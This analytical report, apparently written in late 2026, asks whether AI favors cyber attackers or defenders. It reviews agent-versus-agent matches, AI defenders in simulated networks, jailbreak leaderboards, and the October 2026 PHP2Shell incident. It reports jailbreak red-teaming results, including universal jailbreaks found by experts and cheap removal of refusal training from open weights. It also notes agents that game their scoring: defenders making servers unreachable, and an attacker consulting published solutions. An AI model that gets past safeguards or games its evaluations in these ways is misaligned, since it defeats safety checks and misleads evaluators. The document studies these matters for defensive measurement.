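That is far below 95 percent, but it applies to only one account. An attacker with 31 accounts again has about a 95 percent chance of success, so the value of a ban depends on how hard it is to open another account. Detection inside a company's network works similarly, except that defenders may also learn how the intruder got in and close that route, which lowers the next attempt's chance of success.

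OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5 lists a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual users, and access that depends on how much the company trusts the customer. A test that scores one conversation at a time measures only the monitor, so it can make the whole defense look weaker than it is.

### Attacking and defending agents on the same machine

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, compared attackers with defenders by having them work on the same machines at the same time. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform where security professionals train. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team ran one AI agent to protect its own machine and another to break into its opponent's, and every agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Defenders had full administrator access, while attackers started with only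 the machine's address. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and the platform deducted points whenever a machine's services stopped working.

Two teams in each of 23 matches gives 46 attacks and 46 defenses:

| Outcome | Number of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got in | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
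| Defender did both and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

When fixing a flaw counts as a successful defense, defenders succeed 54.3 percent of the time and attackers 28.3 percent. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 2 percent of the time. The advantage disappears when defenders must also keep services running. Their agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, and only 3 of the 11 matches with a winner were decided by capturing the opponent's data. Neither of the stricter definitions of defense gives a rate significantly different from the attackers' rate.

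A gap that is not statistically significant may still be real. When services are counted, the data are compatible with attackers being 22 percentage points ahead or 14 points behind. The researchers would have needed about 300 attacks and 300 defenses to detect a true ten-point gap reliably. Balassone and colleagues are right that the study counts against a confident claim that AI favors attackers, but it is much weaker evidence that the two sides are level.

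It also compares the success rates of attack and defense, although a failed attack doesn't always count as a successful defense. Nobody got into 33 of the 46 machines, but only 7 of those count as complete defenses. On the other 26, the defender had fixed nothing or had interrupted a service, so both sides failed.

The match results come closer to measuring residual attack success. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had fixed a flaw (32 percent) and 5 of the 21 whose defenders had not (24 percent). Repairs are unlikely to have helped attackers, and with so few cases the difference could easily be luck. A flaw that is easy for the defender to find is also easy for the attacker, who may have used it before the repair or found another. Still, the figures don't show that repairs kept attackers out, which is a good reason not to use repairs as a measure of protection.

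The study is already dated because models released in 2026 are much better at these tasks. The researchers sometimes had to redirect the agents, and 15 minutes is short for an attack with several stages. Only one attacker gained full control of a machine. The researchers, some of whom work for the security company Alias Robotics, end their summary by urging defenders to adopt the kind of AI tools used in the study. They acknowledge that their results may not hold for organizations with old systems and slow repairs.

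### Simulated networks with a defender present

AISI's ranges had no human defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), some of them again from Alias Robotics, ran the same attacks on similar networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. In two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, it had an hour to collect flags, hidden strings that prove it reached a machine. In two more realistic networks, one modeled on a technology company and the other on a health provider and a government agency, the researchers counted the machines the attacker fully controlled.

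| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | Smaller model defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, all defended | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines, all defended | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines in 4 hours | 6 of 13 in 12 hours | 11 of 13 in under 5 hours |
| Health provider and government agency | 16 machines in about 48 hours | 0 in 7 hours | 0 in under 5 hours |

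The zeros in the first two rows are less impressive than they look, because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted stolen flags without penalizing lost service. On the network of 30 machines, the defenders told every machine to refuse connections by default, which made all the servers unreachable. Disconnecting the network would have been a perfect defense by this measure, and a single defending agent came close to doing that for $1.31 in model fees. In the earlier matches, requiring full service cut the defenders' success by more than half, so it could well change these results too.

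Partial defenses did much worse. When the agent protected only one machine, the attacker went around it and still collected 60 to 70 percent of the flags. According to the paper's summary, defenders cut attackers' success to between 0 and 55 percent, but that range omits these cases and the 11 of 13 machines in the table. The scoring is also generous to defenders. A defender of one database gets a success rate of 33 percent, although the attacker took as many flags as it had with nobody defending.

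The two more realistic networks are better evidence, because the defenders had to react to an attack over several hours. At the technology company, Opus 4.6 tripled the time the attack took and nearly halved the number of machines lost. But it overlooked one important system, and the attacker still took control of the company's central user accounts. In the network with the health provider, the defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. This defender had administrator passwords, a full map of the network and a 30-minute head start. Those are reasonable advantages for an organization defending its own systems, though not every organization has an accurate map.

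Comparing 16 machines with zero exaggerates the effect in that last case. The 48 hours without a defender were spread over several sessions, and the attacker took only 3 machines in the first, which lasted about four hours. One defended run lasted seven hours and the other under five. Each of the four also happened only once, and a single attack can fail even if the true success rate is 50 percent or more.

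An organization can run the smaller model, alias2-mini, on its own computers. As an attacker, it collected none of the 164 flags available across eight networks, yet it matched Opus 4.6 as a defender on the networks of 6 and 30 machines. If that pattern held more widely, developers could spread a model that helps defenders and is nearly useless to attackers, which would please both camps. The evidence is thin, because it comes from networks where blocking everything was enough. At the technology company, the same model locked itself out of its own computer after four hours and saved no machines.

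Two other projects add features that these tests lack. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduces a set of openly available ranges in which some machines run protective software. Leading AI systems sometimes got past this software. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes defenders that learned from two million simulated steps and run on an ordinary PC. Simulated employees generate normal traffic on the test network, so the defender has to tell an intruder from someone doing their job. Five people experienced in reading security logs attempted the same task. That is too few for a reliable rate, but the comparison is useful because most organizations would use these agents to replace or assist people.

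### Safeguards on restricted models

The defenses around a restricted AI model have the narrower purpose of stopping customers from using it to do harm. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they screen what users send and what the model returns. A jailbreak is a way past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests of a certain kind, so an attacker who has one does not need to find a new jailbreak for each request.

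In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four restricted models under the same conditions for the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They tried 1,000 attacks that software assembled at random from known techniques, and 500 that experts guided. An attack counted as a success if the model complied with more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

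| Model | Random candidates that worked | Expert-guided candidates that worked | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The 6.3 percent for Grok 4.5 is the share of methods that worked, and each of those methods succeeded on most requests in an area. Failures are therefore correlated, which favors the attacker. After the first success, the rate rises from 6.3 percent to over 75 percent. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result by saying that $58 bought harmful information in every area tested. The technical report's definition required success in only one area.

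Expert guidance raised the success rate about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini, so a developer who reported only the random test would have made its defenses look much stronger than they were. The zeros should also be read with caution, because zero successes in 1,000 tries is compatible with a true rate of 0.3 percent. At that rate, someone who tried another 1,000 candidates would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that worked.

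The larger limitation is that Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defense being attacked. Defenses reported as strong have often failed against such attacks. GPT-5.5 may be an example. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it with either set of candidates, but AISI's experts had developed one in six hours, according to The Decoder, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. The published results don't show whether the updates worked or whether a fixed list of attacks misses what a determined expert would find.

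#### Counting expert hours

AISI's results suggest that a percentage may be the wrong way to measure this kind of defense. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by its first trends report, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The success rate for a skilled attacker with no time limit was therefore 100 percent throughout. But the time an expert needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025.

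The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 comes from a test concerning cyberattacks, so it does not mean that progress then stalled. AISI has generally found biological safeguards to be the strongest. Developers put more effort into them, and they can block more requests while inconveniencing fewer legitimate users. Tracking expert hours over time would therefore require a separate series for each kind of misuse.

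Seven hours is a big improvement but still not much work for an expert. If we assume a plausible fee of $200 an hour, the work costs $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak at random in the two strongest models. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. But if one person does the work and shares the result, others don't have to repeat it, at least until the developer notices.

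More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. Across the models in a public competition that AISI helped run, general ability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack. When FAR.AI compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, the number of successful expert-guided attacks in biology fell from 10 to 0, but the newer model did the same or worse in the other four areas. AISI attributes the differences between models mainly to how much work developers put into defense, which is encouraging because a company can decide to do more.

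### Why a rate describes one defense at one time

Testing a defense usually leads the developer to change it. AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards, for example, revealed dozens of weaknesses and led to repairs. By the time anyone publishes a success rate, the developer may have fixed the faults that produced it, and attackers may have found others. Company networks change too, so the best defense available in January may be outdated by June. A success rate should therefore be reported with the date of the test and the version of the defense. If the developer keeps changing its system without saying so, outsiders can't tell whether last month's figure still holds.

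A low attack success rate on a restricted model is also no evidence of a low rate on an open-weight model, even if the two are equally capable. AISI points out that monitoring and bans don't reach downloaded copies. Users can also cheaply remove the refusal training from those copies. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5, the $14,000 figure would immediately cease to apply.

The available tests are consistent with this. The Decoder reports that when AISI and CAISI examined the open-weight Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work. Anthropic easily got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3. Some early research suggests that developers could keep a model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the training data, though AISI considers it unclear how well that works in practice. For now, strong safeguards on restricted models support the case for a head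 start but not the case for releasing weights.

A hospital can't infer its own risk from these rates either. AISI's attackers begin inside the network, so the hospital would have to multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets that far. If one attempt in 20 gains a foothold and one foothold in five leads to a takeover, each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds. But both inputs are guesses. The chance that a foothold leads to a takeover could be much higher than in a laboratory if the hospital has old equipment that nobody updates, or much lower if a security firm monitors its alarms at night.

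The hospital probably doesn't have the best defense, either. It may have no accurate list of its own machines, let alone an AI agent with administrator access to all of them. It also can't accept every defense that scores well. An agent that protects patient records by making the servers unreachable causes much the same emergency as ransomware, because doctors can't get to the records in either case.

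### What a repeatable public series would need

A series that tested the newest attackers against the newest defenses every year could miss the most important change. Suppose researchers also kept last year's versions of both and obtained these (invented) success rates:

| | 2026 defense | 2027 defense |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 attacker | 20% | 5% |
| 2027 attacker | 60% | 20% |

The newest attacker succeeds against the newest defense 20 percent of the time in both years, so that rate alone would show no change. A diffusion advocate could point out that defenders who updated kept up with much better attackers, while a halt advocate could point out that the rate tripled for those who didn't. The dispute would then shift to how many organizations had updated.

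Keeping old versions is difficult. Hack The Box has discontinued the platform that Balassone and colleagues used, so nobody can repeat their matches exactly. Developers also withdraw or change restricted models, so an open-weight model makes a better reference attacker. It would trail the best restricted models by some months, but its purpose is to stay the same while the defenses change.

The test networks should be partly public and partly secret. Outsiders need public ones to check the method, and *AgentCyberRange* offers open tools that confirm each claimed break-in from recorded evidence. But solutions to public tests end up online. In one trial by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an attacking agent appeared to have found 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers accepted only 14 after noticing that it had looked up published solutions. Technical failures can instead make defenses look stronger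 than they are. Eight of ten runs with an older model ended early because of lost connections and similar faults, and a careless scorer would have counted them as successful defenses.

Each result should include the chance of success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and whether detection ended the run. Simulated employees should use the network throughout, so that a defender loses points for locking them out. The organizers would also need many more runs. A few dozen can reveal a drop in the success rate from 60 percent to 10 percent, but detecting a change from 30 percent to 20 percent takes hundreds. That many runs are affordable at tens of dollars each, but much less so if each one lasts 12 hours and needs supervision.

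FAR.AI's safeguard leaderboard already tests rival models under identical conditions, and Timm and colleagues plan to update it as new ones appear. It would also need a column for adaptive attacks, in which independent experts study each system for a fixed number of hours and report how long they took to defeat it, or that they ran out of time. They could publish those times without revealing their methods. For the results to inform a release decision, the experts would need access to the model while the developer could still postpone the release.

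The organizers should also test an ordinary defense alongside the best one. They could copy the network of a real mid-sized hospital with old scanners and two overworked technicians, and update the copy only when the hospital updates its own network.

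## Whether harm has risen: loss data and the events of October 2026

A hospital's results in a simulated attack matter because they might predict what happens when criminals attack the hospital. Halt and diffusion advocates both want the damage from real attacks to fall. That damage is hard to measure, though, because many victims don't disclose attacks, some never learn that anyone broke in, and yearly totals come out long after the attacks.

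### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

In 2025 Healey and Jain proposed a framework for reading the existing figures together, sorted into three groups: threat (how attackers have to operate), vulnerability (how easy software is to attack) and consequence (how much damage follows). For each group they ask what we would see if defenders were gaining. For example, if stolen passwords stopped working, attackers would have to exploit software, which is harder. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the framework because until then he had only a "hand-wavy" answer to who was winning.

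The figures on threat and vulnerability had mostly improved. Mandiant's clients took more than 400 days to detect and remove an intruder in 2011 and about a dozen days in the latest data. The improvement remains even without ransomware cases, in which the attackers announce themselves. Veracode, which scans software for flaws, found that 52 percent of applications were free of the most common serious web flaws in 2025, up from 32 percent in 2020.

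Most measures of harm had worsened. Cyentia, a firm that analyzes security data, found that companies reported 6.5 times as many incidents per quarter as in 2008 and that the median loss was 15.2 times as high after adjusting for inflation. Companies grew over that time, but the median loss still rose nearly eightfold as a share of revenue. Some of the increase in incidents may come from companies reporting a larger share of them.

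Companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were a third less likely to have an incident than in 2008, while small businesses were twice as likely. Cyentia also says that a typical firm was 3.7 times as likely, which is hard to reconcile with the other two figures. Either medium-sized firms did much worse than both groups, or the calculations differ. We would still expect the split between large and small firms if the best defenders improved while the slowest organizations fell behind.

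Ransomware gangs' income can fall while their victims' total losses rise. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found that the gangs took in 35 percent less in 2024, although the number of victims was at or near a record. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 companies one year and half of them pay $1 million each, for a total of $500 million. The next year the gangs attack 1,300 companies, but only a quarter pay, so their income falls 35 percent to $325 million. If every victim also spends $2 million on recovery, recovery costs rise from $2 billion to $2.6 billion, and victims' total losses, including ransoms, rise from $2.5 billion to $2.925 billion.

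Healey and Jain concluded that defenders were doing better than the headlines suggested, but that the damage hadn't fallen. One explanation they offer is that pressure drives the weakest attackers out of business, and the survivors are more capable. They also compare security with carbon emissions, which rose with economic output until some countries separated the two. By analogy, losses could rise every year while losses per dollar of online business fell. A public series tracking losses per dollar would be more informative than a raw total.

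Most of these series end by early 2025, before AI models could write exploits reliably. Verizon's patching figures, at least, have since worsened.

Verizon's finding that exploiting a software flaw has become the most common way to break in is harder to interpret. Under Healey and Jain's framework, this should be good news because it means attackers have had to give up easier methods, but that assumes exploiting software is difficult. If an AI model makes it easy, the same shift could mean that attackers have found a better method, and there would be no agreement on whether a rise in this indicator is good or bad for defenders.

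Full-year loss totals for 2026 won't be available until 2027, so anyone who wants to know whether AI increased the damage that autumn has to look at individual events.

### Why counts of reported flaws are a poor substitute

The number of newly reported flaws is available much sooner, and it rose steeply in 2026. Lambert reproduces a chart on which the increase looks exponential. But the damage depends on how many of those flaws attackers exploit, how many victims each attack reaches and how much each victim loses. For example, if reported flaws rise from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share that attackers exploit falls from 0.5 to 0.2 percent, exploited flaws fall from 250 to 200.

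The catalog also counts a flaw in an obscure program the same as one that affects most of the web. Two of the incidents of October 2026 involved PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers, and Plex, a program for streaming videos from a home computer. The PHP flaws added two entries to the CVE catalog and the Plex flaws added four. Plex therefore counts twice as much as PHP, even though one analysis found PHP running at 5.1 million internet addresses.

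### What people predicted

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and warnings followed within days. Lambert, who studies open-weight models and supports their release, later collected several of them. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Anthropic wrote that such capabilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, expected chaos if attackers had a supply of unknown flaws in nearly all software. In *Claude Mythos #2*, he wrote that the model had to be restricted to defenders while they fixed the most important programs.

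Others thought the danger was exaggerated. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", though he still wanted governments to control such releases. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, made a narrower point in a June interview (Hendrix 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). He said that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws and was especially good at writing exploits, but that models of its class were not uniquely good. If he was right, keeping Mythos from attackers would delay them less than the warnings implied.

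In July, Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the debate should move beyond denying attackers access to the leading models. He was concerned about fraud as well as software flaws, and wrote that scammers could use an open-weight model to run long scams in convincing language with little human supervision. Counts of exploited software would not include losses from such fraud.

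Lambert had already criticized the reaction in April. In *Interconnects*, he summarized the opposing argument as a fear that digital infrastructure would not be ready for an open-weight equivalent of Mythos. He went further in a claim that *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) dates to October 6, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected more security incidents in that case, but thought they would look like an acceleration of existing trends, not a sudden change in risk.

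Lambert's evidence was GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits. Z.ai announced it on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That gave attackers about 39 days to download and use it by October 6. Lambert saw little public evidence of serious harm from it.

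A few weeks earlier, the security practitioner Sanabria (2026) noted in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that attackers were using AI to write fraudulent emails, clone websites and carry out parts of their operations, but that their use of zero-days hadn't increased. He guessed that criminals were still making enough money from flaws several years old that they had no reason to look for new ones. If he was right, the absence of new kinds of attack was weak evidence about what the models could do. He also expected criminals to adopt AI quickly once it could carry out a whole attack.

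None of the warnings Lambert quoted gave a date, a number of victims or a sum of money, though he called them a falsifiable prediction. He also did not say what would count as "fine". Wiblin's warning is the closest to being testable, because a disaster ought to be visible, but it was about what would happen if hostile actors obtained Mythos itself.

### How defenders found and fixed the PHP flaws

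PHP2Shell is the nickname for the two PHP flaws. Either could let a stranger without a password run code on a web server by sending it a request. By a common estimate, about 70 percent of websites use PHP.

One flaw occurs when PHP runs out of memory while assembling data from a request. PHP then jumps straight to its cleanup routine, which treats the half-finished data as complete. An attacker who puts the right content in the request can use this mistake to take control of the server. The other flaw occurs when PHP frees the memory that held some information about a request but keeps a reference to that memory. The server may then use that reference while handling a later request.

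An outside security audit had raised the memory flaw in 2024, according to a statement by the nonprofit PHP Foundation reported in Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). The security team knew of no way to use the flaw to take over a server and feared that any fix would slow PHP down or break programs that depended on it. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

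The flaws became a higher priority because researchers used AI to show that an attack was possible. On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported both flaws to the foundation. Calif's researchers had used OpenAI models and a good deal of human expertise to build working exploits, through an OpenAI program called Patch the Planet. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found the flaws.

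Accounts of the discovery differ in detail. Tom's Hardware credits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Greig reports that Calif credited another researcher with the original discovery and the exploit. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, writes that Wiz used in-house models. According to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Wiz says turning the flaws into an attack had been at the edge of what human researchers could do, and that the leading AI models made it much easier. One of Calif's researchers cautioned that no model finds every such flaw with simple prompts.

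The repair took 71 days from Calif's report, even though the foundation made it the top priority. The team planned to publish the fix on October 22, after giving it privately to the organizations that package PHP for different operating systems. The plan fell apart two days before that date. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the foundation's timeline in UTC:

- October 20, about 15:00: the flaws' CVE numbers begin to spread online, without technical details.
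- October 20, 19:30: the PHP project issues a public warning and moves the release forward by a day.
- October 20, about 20:00: Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working. It deletes the video, but copies circulate.
- October 21, 07:41: Chainguard, a software security company that had received the fix in advance, publishes software containing it.
- October 21, 14:00: PHP releases the fix to everyone.

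For more than six hours, attackers could study Chainguard's version while most users had nothing to install. The foundation criticized the company for this. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision and said the company had released the fix to the public, not only to its customers. The article also reports that a consultant innocently leaked the CVE numbers, posting them to warn other PHP users because his contact had told him there was no embargo.

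The first known attack came too early for the leaks to explain it. Amazon recorded an attempt against its honeypots on October 17, three days before the CVE numbers began to spread, and says it doesn't know how the attacker got the details. Counted from the fix, the time to exploit was −4 days. An earlier leak would show how hard it is to keep a secret among dozens of organizations. The attack would be much stronger evidence about what attackers can now do if the attacker found the flaws independently, perhaps with an AI model.

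### Attempts, shutdowns and confirmed break-ins

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of websites, added protections about nine hours before the public announcement, including for non-paying customers. The Vanguard USA, drawing on reports in WIRED and The Guardian, says Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. By October 22, Cloudflare's chief executive was describing millions of attempts.

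Millions of attempts don't necessarily mean millions of victims, or even many attackers, since one person with a script can try a million websites. PHP2Shell is also difficult to use. An attacker has to adapt the exploit to the version of PHP, its extensions and the application running on it, and usually can't see why an attempt failed. Some configurations may not be exploitable in practice. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) says researchers confirmed attacks on one common setup, Apache with PHP built in, but relied only on reading the source code for two others.

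The precautions also caused disruption. Security agencies in Britain and the European Union advised organizations that couldn't install the fix immediately to consider disconnecting the affected systems, according to ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution, and Greig reports that companies and governments elsewhere took down hundreds of websites. These shutdowns harmed people who couldn't use the services, whether or not anyone had attacked the services. A halt advocate might count that harm as caused by AI, while a diffusion advocate might attribute it to the repair of a flaw that had been there for decades.

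Amazon said on October 21 that attackers were broadly exploiting the flaws, while the PHP Foundation had seen no successful exploitation by October 24. Both statements could be true, because security companies often use "exploitation" for an attempt. CISA also accepts evidence of attempted attacks when it adds a flaw to its catalog, so its listing of PHP2Shell on October 26 didn't establish that anyone had suffered a loss.

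Clearer evidence came the same day. According to a chronology of the month's incidents by the security company Hacktron, Dream Research had found a campaign that took full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in the Linux kernel. The firewalls were in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and two belonged to an organization affiliated with the US government. Palo Alto's researchers verified the attackers' tools and results. Dream Research saw signs that the attackers had used AI to build some of their tools, but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

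Wiz, by contrast, had not seen a complete PHP2Shell attack succeed on the systems it monitors. The count of twenty-four firewalls is a lower limit, since other victims may not have noticed or reported an intrusion. It is also a poor measure of the damage, because an intruder who controls a firewall may be able to reach much of the network it protects.

Four other flaws or sets of flaws received attention at about the same time. A flaw in the decoder for Brotli, a Google compression format that many web servers can decode, could let an attacker run code. GitLab, which companies use to store and manage source code, fixed a flaw with the highest possible severity score nine days after fixing a related one. Press accounts often grouped these flaws with PHP2Shell, but GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that the PHP flaws didn't affect its product, which doesn't use PHP to serve web requests.

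| Flaw | Fix released | Known attempts | Confirmed break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | October 21 | From October 17 | 24 firewalls in one campaign |
| Brotli | October 21 | By October 26 | Few public details |
| Plex | Early August | From October 17 | Yes, number unknown |
| GitLab, highest severity | October 21 | None reported | None reported |
| GitLab, related flaw | October 12 | By October 20 | None confirmed at the best-documented target |

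On October 27, CISA cited active exploitation of the Brotli flaw. The threat-intelligence firm ELLIO recorded one attempt and replayed it in a laboratory, where the last stage failed 50 times out of 50.

The most severe GitLab flaw led to no reported attacks, while the Plex flaws led to confirmed attacks more than two months after Plex released a fix. A researcher published a description of the Plex flaws on October 16, and within about a day attackers were installing software that mined cryptocurrency or routed traffic through victims' machines. This fits Sanabria's view that criminals prefer whatever is easy, since the attackers needed only a public description and people who hadn't updated.

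Even a conscientious team can get a repair wrong, as happened with the related GitLab flaw. Attackers targeted Alpine Linux, a volunteer-run operating system project, on October 20 and 21. The project had updated GitLab, but had mistakenly installed the version just before the one with the fix. It then installed a newer version, which didn't fix the flaw either, because the repair was in a component that GitLab supplied only with its official packages. Alpine found no evidence that the attackers had succeeded but couldn't rule it out, so it rebuilt the system, reset every password and replaced its secret keys.

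Some organizations were also slow to install the PHP fixes. Wiz found that the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67 percent in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organizations still had at least one. Many copies of PHP are inside other companies' products, as with the firewalls. By October 28 the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products. It had confirmed 218 as vulnerable and 144 as fixed, and was still investigating 354.

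Nobody knows how many servers will stay vulnerable. Tom's Hardware reported that 73 percent of PHP installations were running versions that no longer receive updates. The analysis that found 5.1 million addresses identified such versions at 758,000 of them, about 15 percent, but this is a minimum because servers can hide their version number. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. If attackers learn to adapt the exploit more easily, those systems could still be compromised in 2027.

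### How much October reveals about open-weight models

PHP2Shell is weak evidence about the effects of releasing model weights. Calif reported the flaws on August 11, three days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and more than two weeks before anyone outside the company could download it. The models identified in accounts of the discovery were restricted. If Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3, the PHP team would still have had to repair the flaws, and the news could have leaked in the same way.

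An open-weight model might have helped the attackers who followed to work out the flaws from Chainguard's early release, or to adapt the exploit to a particular firewall. The attempt of October 17 and the firewall campaign are therefore more relevant to the dispute than the discovery of the flaws. Investigators do not know which model, if any, the attackers used in either case.

In a test that bears more directly on this, Hacktron asked AI models to adapt a PHP2Shell exploit to a new target. The leading restricted models succeeded within hours, while the open-weight models it tested failed. Hacktron sells security services and expects the gap to narrow, but the result poses a problem for both camps.

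Diffusion advocates can cite this result as evidence that open-weight models weren't responsible for much of the harm in October. But it also suggests that restrictions were keeping a useful capability from attackers when it mattered most. If the result holds for GLM-5.3, it also weakens Lambert's argument, which relied on that model having reached the level of Mythos. A quiet September would then show only that the world could cope with a model weaker than Mythos.

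The month does provide evidence about what defenders can do with a head start. They used AI to learn that an old flaw was dangerous, and they had a repair ready before attacks became widespread. Several teams also found the same flaws. This is mildly encouraging, since in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model high levels of investment favor defenders partly because the two sides' searches overlap. But the overlap may be exaggerated here, because the 2024 audit had already pointed to one of the flaws and could have guided later searchers.

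Overlap also means that attackers with similar models could find what defenders find. If both sides had discovered the PHP flaws on August 11, attackers would have had 71 days before the fix, instead of the four days between the first known attempted attack and the release. In this case, repair took longer than discovery, and a better bug-finding model would not have removed the PHP team's worry about breaking other people's software.

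### Lambert's reassessment

On October 25, in the podcast notes *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert and his co-host asked whether they had been wrong about open-weight models and security. Lambert returned to his claim in an essay on October 30, after what people had begun to call "Black October". He wrote that he largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it, and that he was not a security expert.

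He did retract the word "fine", at least for readers who had not been expecting a difficult period. He now expected the software industry to have to make expensive changes to how it works. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described a new era of instability without predicting catastrophe, and judged Mowshowitz's warning of chaos more reasonable than the others. He noted that the chaos had so far mostly affected people who run large digital products, though that could change.

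Critics had told Lambert that the AI safety community never predicted a true disaster. He answered with the quotations from Wiblin and Anthropic, and argued that what matters is how the public and the federal government understood the warnings. Wiblin did use the word "disaster". Anthropic's statement that the fallout "could be severe" is much weaker, and nothing that happened in October contradicts it, though a warning that is right about the risk can still lead people to expect the wrong thing.

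Lambert also argues that a flaw is only one step toward harm. In Epoch AI's experiment, GLM-5.3 built a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page. This is a fair reason not to treat every exploit as a disaster. It is less reassuring about PHP2Shell, where the attacker contacts the server directly and no user has to do anything. Even then, adapting the exploit to each target is a substantial obstacle.

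Lambert also mentioned a security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, linking to an October 29 TechCrunch report that described hackers suspected of stealing billions. If confirmed, that sum might exceed all the other direct losses of the month. Lambert cautioned that the cryptocurrency industry is a poor indicator of new harm to society because it has always had large thefts. For the dispute about AI, the size of the theft would matter less than whether the thieves could have carried it out without a model.

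On October 22 Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote that things would get "a lot worse before they get better" and that defenders needed to hold on for about 18 months, as Sundararajan reports. Anthropic's deputy security chief had reportedly given the same figure in June. The difficult period would end in December 2027 if counted from June, but in April 2028 if counted from October, and if the end date keeps moving back, the forecast can't be proved wrong. Sundararajan adds that AI companies have a commercial interest in such warnings, because they can sell both the models that find flaws and the protection against them.

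### The missing comparison and the delay before harm appears

Lambert's claim was about a scenario in which anyone could download Mythos in April. October was different because companies in Project Glasswing had spent four months using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws before GLM-5.3 became available. Those repairs may be one reason the following weeks were quiet. Low harm after a delayed release could mean either that the delay was unnecessary or that it worked.

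A release in April would also have let defenders at small software projects use the model immediately, without an invitation from Anthropic, and some would have found serious flaws months earlier. The outcome would then have depended on whether they could repair those flaws faster than criminals could build attacks. Judging by the PHP team's 71 days, at least one important project probably could not have.

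Researchers could roughly estimate the effect of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, by comparing software it can attack easily with software where it usually fails, and checking whether break-ins rose faster in the first group after August. They would have to allow for attackers' existing interest in some products, and for the possibility that restricted models improved the defenses of others. Simply comparing October with September would mix the effect of GLM-5.3 with the effects of everything else that changed, including the leak of the PHP flaws.

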